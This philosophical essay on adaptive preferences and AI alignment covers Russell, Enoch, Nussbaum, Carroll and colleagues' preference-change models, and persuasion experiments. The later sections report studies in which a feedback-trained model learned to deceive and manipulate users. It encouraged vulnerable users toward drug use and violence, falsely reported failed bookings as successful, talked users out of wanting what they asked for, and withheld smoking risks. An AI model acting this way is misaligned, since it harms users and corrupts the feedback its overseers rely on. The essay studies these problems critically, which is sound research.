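Jayamma knew what the men earned, so to address her case Harsanyi would have to rely on his 1977 requirement of a state of mind suited to rational choice. Nussbaum accepts that terror or a habit of thinking oneself worthless would seem to rule out such a state. But if the definition requires a sense of one's own dignity and freedom from traditional hierarchy, it already contains much of an account of how people ought to live, which Harsanyi had meant to do without. His 1992 version helps less because it leaves in place most differences that come from social influence.

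It is also risky to stretch the definition, because once an observer may treat contentment as evidence of damage, a poor or disabled person can do little to prove that she means what she says. If she protests, the observer can take this for loyalty to her oppressors and count it as further evidence. Enoch reports the philosopher Peter Railton's claim that people with permanent colostomy bags are happier than they had expected, and happier than patients whose bags are temporary, but would still prefer to live without one. They have adjusted their feelings without losing their preference. An outsider who took their happiness for self-deception would be wrong, and would probably have misjudged beforehand how unhappy they would be.

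The same caution applies to poverty. A woman who enters a polygamous marriage may be making the best choice her community allows. Enoch argues that taking this option away without improving the others would wrong her further. But her choice does not justify the community in giving her so few options. She consented to this marriage over remaining unmarried there, but not to having only those alternatives.

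### When adaptation undermines autonomy

Enoch tries to say what is wrong with adaptive preferences without condemning all of them. Giving up an impossible ambition can make a life go better, and for someone living under oppression it may be a way to survive. He still thinks there is something irrational about adapting in this way, because an option does not become less good when it is out of reach. But he denies that this irrationality makes the new preference any less the person's own.

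Enoch's central case is a woman who starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. One common theory, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, counts a desire as autonomous if the person also wants to have it. This woman meets that condition because she endorses her preference completely, which Enoch takes as a sign of how deep the oppression goes. The fault can't lie simply in what she prefers, because a woman in a society with no such custom might make the same sacrifice out of love, and it could be her own choice.

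Enoch proposes that a preference is less autonomous when injustice to the person helped to cause it in the right sort of way. He needs the qualification "in the right sort of way" because some injustices cause preferences without seeming to affect whose they are. If a kidnapper locks a man in a room for years with little but a piano, and the man comes to love playing, the crime helped to cause his preference but seems irrelevant to whether the preference is his. Enoch admits that he cannot state the qualification exactly. He also thinks that autonomy comes in degrees, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played, and that a person can later make such a preference her own by knowingly endorsing it.

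If he is right, a machine could never distinguish the two self-sacrificing women by behaviour alone, because they act alike and may answer every question about their wishes alike. It would need information about how each came to want what she wants, and a standard for judging which parts of that history were unjust. Such a standard expresses a value, and Russell hoped to build machines without putting anyone's values into them.

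The proposal also does not fit easily into Harsanyi's theory. Enoch compares a simple preference to an itch, which gives a reason to scratch regardless of its cause. A theory that measures welfare by preferences could discount those with an unjust history, but he doubts there would be a good reason to. He thinks the loss is instead that a person who acts on a preference produced by injustice misses the good of being the author of her own life.

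This does not make it permissible to interfere. Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from having the last word about one's life, which he calls sovereignty. The starving woman is not living by her own deep commitments in how she eats, so one strong reason for leaving her alone is missing or weaker. But stopping her would still take the last word from her. Intervention also often fails, and outsiders will find it hard to know whether she has adapted or is making the best of bad options. Enoch left the question of how much sovereignty matters to later work. He thinks the state should try to prevent the injustices that produce such preferences, which does not require overruling anyone.

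### Other standards, and who decides

Nussbaum proposes instead a list of central human capabilities, meaning things that people should be able to do and be. On this view, Jayamma has a claim to equal treatment at work whether or not she asks for it. Policy should aim to give people these capabilities, even if they disagree with the list, and let them decide whether to use them. Nussbaum still gives people's desires some weight, and she counts it in favour of her list that informed people would largely agree with it.

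De Vita proposes a similar division of labour based on resources. He wants institutions to guarantee everyone a fair share of basic goods and opportunities, without asking whether each person's preferences are autonomous. What people do with their share is then generally up to them. Officials don't have to diagnose anyone, which is an advantage over both Harsanyi's appeal to true preferences and Enoch's appeal to the histories of preferences. But someone still has to decide what goes into the basic share. The approach also gives limited guidance to a machine helping one person with one decision, since the machine usually cannot change what society provides.

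Gabriel considers whether AI should instead serve a person's interests, understood as what is objectively good for her. He lists health, nutrition, shelter, education, relationships, self-worth and autonomy, and thinks people disagree about these much less than about which ends are rational. A machine that followed this standard would not treat the village's dirty water as satisfactory. But if a person rejected something that was good for her by this standard, the machine would have to weigh her autonomy against her other interests, and whoever set the weights would in effect decide the outcome.

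Gabriel goes beyond interests and prefers to align AI with principles, because interests do not settle how to weigh one person's claims against another's. Principles can combine some room for personal direction with fixed limits. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. Under that principle, a person has the final say on anything that concerns only herself, including her own deprivation. Other principles would give her less freedom and more protection. Gabriel therefore regards choosing the principles as the main problem, and looks for fair ways to choose them that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

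*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet the standards of a good assistant, which might include telling a malnourished user about her condition even if she had not asked. Everyone with a stake in the system should help agree on these norms, which take priority over a user's wishes when the two conflict. The paper argues that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons, and that the theory of rational choice does not explain which preferences are acceptable.

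Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a machine should be able to represent missing preferences. A person may have no preference at all between two lives, because she has never compared them or because they involve values she cannot rank. Without this ability, a machine might record Jayamma's silence as satisfaction with her wages when she had never considered that equal pay was possible. If it could represent the gap, it would have reason to tell her about equal pay, but not yet to choose for her.

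Agreement on norms is meant to correct for preferences distorted by deprivation, but the agreement can be distorted too. Elster, writing about political discussion, observed that people in a minority often conform, without being forced, to avoid the discomfort of dissent. If the kiln's owners, its male workers and Jayamma had met to agree on how an AI system should set wages, she might well have accepted the existing scale.

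## Preferences changed by the machine itself

A machine whose objective is to satisfy people's preferences might deliberately change them into ones that are easier to satisfy, since this would also achieve its objective. The results could resemble the adaptive preferences Elster described, which form without anyone planning them.

Suppose Harriet values A at 10 and B at 2, and the machine can alter her so that she values B at 12 and A at 1:

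| | Leave her alone and supply A | Alter her and supply B |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by her present preferences | 10 | 2 |
| Judged by her later preferences | 1 | 12 |

If the machine measures satisfaction by the preferences Harriet has when she receives the thing, it compares 10 with 12 and changes her preferences. She will then be pleased with the result. The off-switch game excludes this possibility by assuming that her preferences stay fixed while the robot learns about them.

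The 10 and the 12 come from different sets of preferences, so they may not share a scale. The two rows still rank the options in opposite orders, and the machine could still have an incentive to change Harriet's preferences. If A is scarce and B is plentiful, it can give Harriet her first choice more often once she prefers B.

Under preference autonomy, Harriet's own preferences are the test of what is good for her, but the preferences she has before and after the machine changes them are both her own. Harsanyi's corrections for ignorance and carelessness may not help choose between them, because she could know all the facts and reason perfectly both before and after the change.

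### Russell on changing preferences

On pages 240 to 245 of *Human Compatible*, Russell says Harsanyi's principle seems to imply that nobody else should change a person's preferences. He thinks this is impossible, since every experience changes them and a useful robot cannot avoid giving people new experiences. The principle also does not require it, because it concerns what is good for a person and sets no rule about how preferences may form. Harsanyi himself was happy for some preferences to change, as when an engineering student comes to love mathematics.

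Russell also does not want to freeze preferences. Few people today would want machines to carry out the wishes of ancient Romans, who enjoyed gladiator fights and kept slaves, and later generations may be just as appalled by how people now treat animals. His machines would therefore serve the current preferences of living people and keep up as these change. But a machine that does this and also plans ahead gains by changing Harriet's preferences.

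Russell distinguishes preference update from preference change. If Harriet tries a new fruit and finds that she hates it, she has learned about a preference she already had, which is an update. A drug or brain surgery that reversed her tastes would change her preferences. Updates cause no trouble for preference autonomy, but they can be hard to tell from changes. Harriet might come to prefer an option after trying it for a month at the machine's suggestion, either because she discovered that she liked it or because she got used to it.

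Russell sees two problems with preference change. First, it is unclear which preferences should govern a decision when they change, as when patients fall seriously ill and their wishes about end-of-life care shift dramatically. Second, there seems to be no rational basis for choosing to change one's preferences. If Harriet prefers A, it is unclear why she would undergo something that will make her choose B.

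Russell's classic case is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering onto the rocks. He had his sailors plug their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Russell takes it as obvious that Ulysses wanted them to respect his earlier preferences. But Ulysses foresaw the change, left instructions about it and knew it would pass. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives a harder case. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Unlike Ulysses, she is not under a spell, and she may simply have changed her mind.

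### Meta-preferences

Russell's tentative solution is for machines to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how their preferences may be changed. These concern the process of change, not the resulting preferences. If Harriet says she would like to want less cake, Russell thinks she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference.

Russell calls a process preference-neutral if a person does not expect it to push her preferences in any particular direction. His examples are travelling widely, joining a community that debates many moral traditions, and spending time alone to think. Going through such a process is like running an experiment, since the person cannot predict the result but expects to be better off for it. Neutrality alone does not make a process acceptable, since few people would expect, for example, a blow to the head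 to improve their preferences.

Russell admits that some people will dispute whether his examples are neutral. Another difficulty is that neutrality depends on who is predicting. Harriet may have no idea how six months abroad would change her, while a machine with data on thousands of similar travellers might predict this quite well. Among processes that are all neutral from her point of view, it could then pick the one that leaves her easiest to satisfy.

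Meta-preferences can be manipulated too. Suppose Harriet objects to any machine secretly altering her tastes. A machine that can make her value B may also be able to remove that objection, and afterwards she will approve of what it did. Asking her again at intervals may not help because, as Carroll and colleagues note, a person may ask to keep the preferences a machine has locked in.

Designers could instead give authority to the meta-preferences Harriet held before the machine influenced her, just as the sailors followed the orders Ulysses gave before he heard the song. That would protect her in the simple case, but it would not help someone who has used an AI assistant since childhood and never formed adult meta-preferences without its influence. It could also stop Harriet from revising her meta-preferences for good reasons, for instance if she decided that she had been too suspicious of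 therapy. And the machine cannot learn from Harriet the rule that earlier meta-preferences take priority, since her later self may reject it, so somebody else has to choose that rule.

Russell also expects people to be tempted to engineer better preferences. In a mild version, every high-school student could spend a few months living in at least two other cultures. He thinks people will want to go further and use education, perhaps with help from machines, to increase altruism and reduce sadism, pride and envy, but he advises "extreme caution". Such changes would also make people easier to satisfy at the same time, since an envious person is worse off whenever a neighbour does well. A machine maximising total satisfaction would therefore have an incentive to make these changes whether or not they made people better.

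### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of the problem. In a standard Markov decision process, a machine in state s takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function R scores the step. Their version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function. Judged by one fixed θ, a course of H steps is worth

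R_θ(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach. Harriet's situation is ambiguous in this sense.

In one example, an AI system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories that would turn him into a believer. The first exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences, but each later exposure is worth +100 by his new ones. If the system adds up his satisfaction as he feels it at each step and plans at least three steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him. Most people would say that Bob's original preferences should count. But the same numbers could describe a change that looks like an improvement, so we cannot tell from the mathematics alone which preferences are the right ones.

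The paper compares eight definitions of what an aligned machine should maximise:

| Definition | Preferences that judge the outcome | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Rewards changing her if she is easier to satisfy afterwards |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores every objection she had earlier |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can lock her in, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
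| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have developed without the machine | Gives up on improving her preferences beyond that, and can still push her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, provided the machine leaves their development unaffected | May leave the machine almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, for the present step only | Still allows some influence, and makes the machine less capable |
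| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Initial reward gives the machine no credit for changing a person's preferences, but it can still favor a life the person comes to dislike. The paper's counterexample, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If his AI assistant encourages him, he will become one, but he will then dislike the life, with a reward of −10 per step. Initial reward is calculated from his original preferences, so the assistant maximizes it by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there.

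How far ahead the machine plans also matters. Suppose the values in Harriet's example are daily, and altering her takes seven days, during which she gets nothing. Over N days, leaving her alone yields 10N and altering her yields 12(N − 7), which is more once N exceeds 42. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a machine maximising real-time reward will make an irreversible change if it plans far enough ahead and the change allows higher average satisfaction than the machine could ever achieve without it. But planning only a short way ahead has dangers too. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and only later erodes users' trust in a site, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

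ParetoUD, the authors' proposal, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could reach. It then excludes any policy if another is better according to at least one of those sets and worse according to none. The authors worry mainly that this is too cautious, and in Bob's case it permits only inaction. In Harriet's case it is too permissive. Suppose inaction is worth 0, supplying A is worth 10 by her present preferences and 1 by her altered ones, and altering her preferences and supplying B is worth 2 and 12. Both policies pass, because each is better than inaction by both sets of preferences and neither is better than the other by both. The test would rule out altering her preferences only if the alteration itself were a loss of more than 2 by her present ones.

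The model can represent such a loss only indirectly, because its reward functions do not score the change from one set of preferences to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring these changes so that the model can represent meta-preferences. They assume that the machine knows all of the person's possible preferences and how these change, so the problem remains even without the uncertainty at the centre of Russell's original proposal.

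### Limits on influence

A more recent proposal tries to regulate influence instead of avoiding it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that machines will inevitably shape preferences and that designers should set limits on how. They propose five:

- Inner coherence: the machine should not set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values against each other.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should approve of the course of events when she looks back on it.
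- Bounded influence: the machine should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences rest.
- Empowerment: when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these meta-preferences, but designers would impose them, whereas Russell's machines would learn meta-preferences from each person. Their ultimate target also differs from Harsanyi's because it combines satisfied preferences with objective elements of human flourishing. The rule about factual errors is closest to Harsanyi's view, since it would protect people from mistakes like Ron's about medicine.

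Reflective endorsement does little for Harriet, because it relies on the preferences she has at the end. Once altered, she approves.

Bounded influence does better. It compares her expected preferences under the machine with those under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. If Δₜ is the distance between the two at time t, the machine must satisfy

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B, with every Δₜ below a maximum δ

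If distance means the total change in the values Harriet places on A and B, altering her preferences moves them by 9 + 10 = 19, which a strict enough δ forbids. But since the sum counts the distance at every step, a lasting change, good or bad, keeps using up the budget B. A teacher who gave a student a lifelong love of music would use up much of that budget.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how large B and δ should be, how to measure distance and which baseline to use. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison for an educational system. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path involves discrimination or addiction. Designers would then have to decide which changes count as improvements, and the proposal includes no method for deciding this.

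### Feeds and user feedback

Russell thinks that simple machines have already changed people's preferences. On pages 8 and 9 of *Human Compatible* he argues that social-media algorithms designed to maximise clicks learned to make their users more predictable. People with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithms pushed users towards extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the results.

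The evidence for Russell's claim is indirect. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, people randomly assigned to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The second result fits Russell's claim, but deactivation removes friends' posts and news along with the ranking algorithm. Neither experiment compared a feed that maximises clicks with one that does not, so they neither confirm nor refute his explanation.

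Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed more directly that a machine can learn to manipulate people for approval, though they tested this only on simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who would reward it for doing so. When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to identify them from background cues and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem.

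The therapy users already wanted to do these things, so the model was indulging their preferences. The experiment's booking assistant came closer to changing Harriet's preferences. When its booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter such lies out of the training data, it learned to respond to these failures by making users want the booking less, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

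In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. These results show what the model learned to do, but they cannot establish how real people's preferences would respond to it.

### Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion does not necessarily violate autonomy. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They add that the line between the two may not be sharp, for instance when someone selects only the facts that support a case.

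*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

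The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart, so giving people many factual claims does not necessarily help them with preference update.

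Most of the effect had faded among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot changed people's attitudes much less than one openly persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes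 by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is reassuring about chatbots that slip arguments into everyday use, but it is weaker evidence about the machine in Harriet's example, which would choose whatever methods worked. The researchers told their chatbot what to argue, whereas Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned by trial and error what earned approval and from whom.

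Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is still no evidence outside experiments of AI changing minds on the scale these studies would suggest. One reason may be that chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations, as Velez and colleagues point out.

None of these experiments establishes a lasting preference change in Russell's sense. Velez and colleagues measured policy attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues did the same in three of their experiments and measured donations in the fourth. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports a study that comes closer to measuring preferences, in which a six-minute conversation moved support for a US presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. But someone can switch candidates because her beliefs about what they will do have changed, even if she wants the same things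 for her country as before.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could help distinguish misinforming people from changing what they want. Language models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief, and later corrections reversed the increase. The study measured beliefs, but researchers could also check whether corrections reverse a change in preferences. Suppose a machine had led people to favour B over A. If they went back to A once they had the facts, the machine had only misinformed them. If they still favoured B months later, and had not discovered a liking they already had, it would have changed what they wanted.
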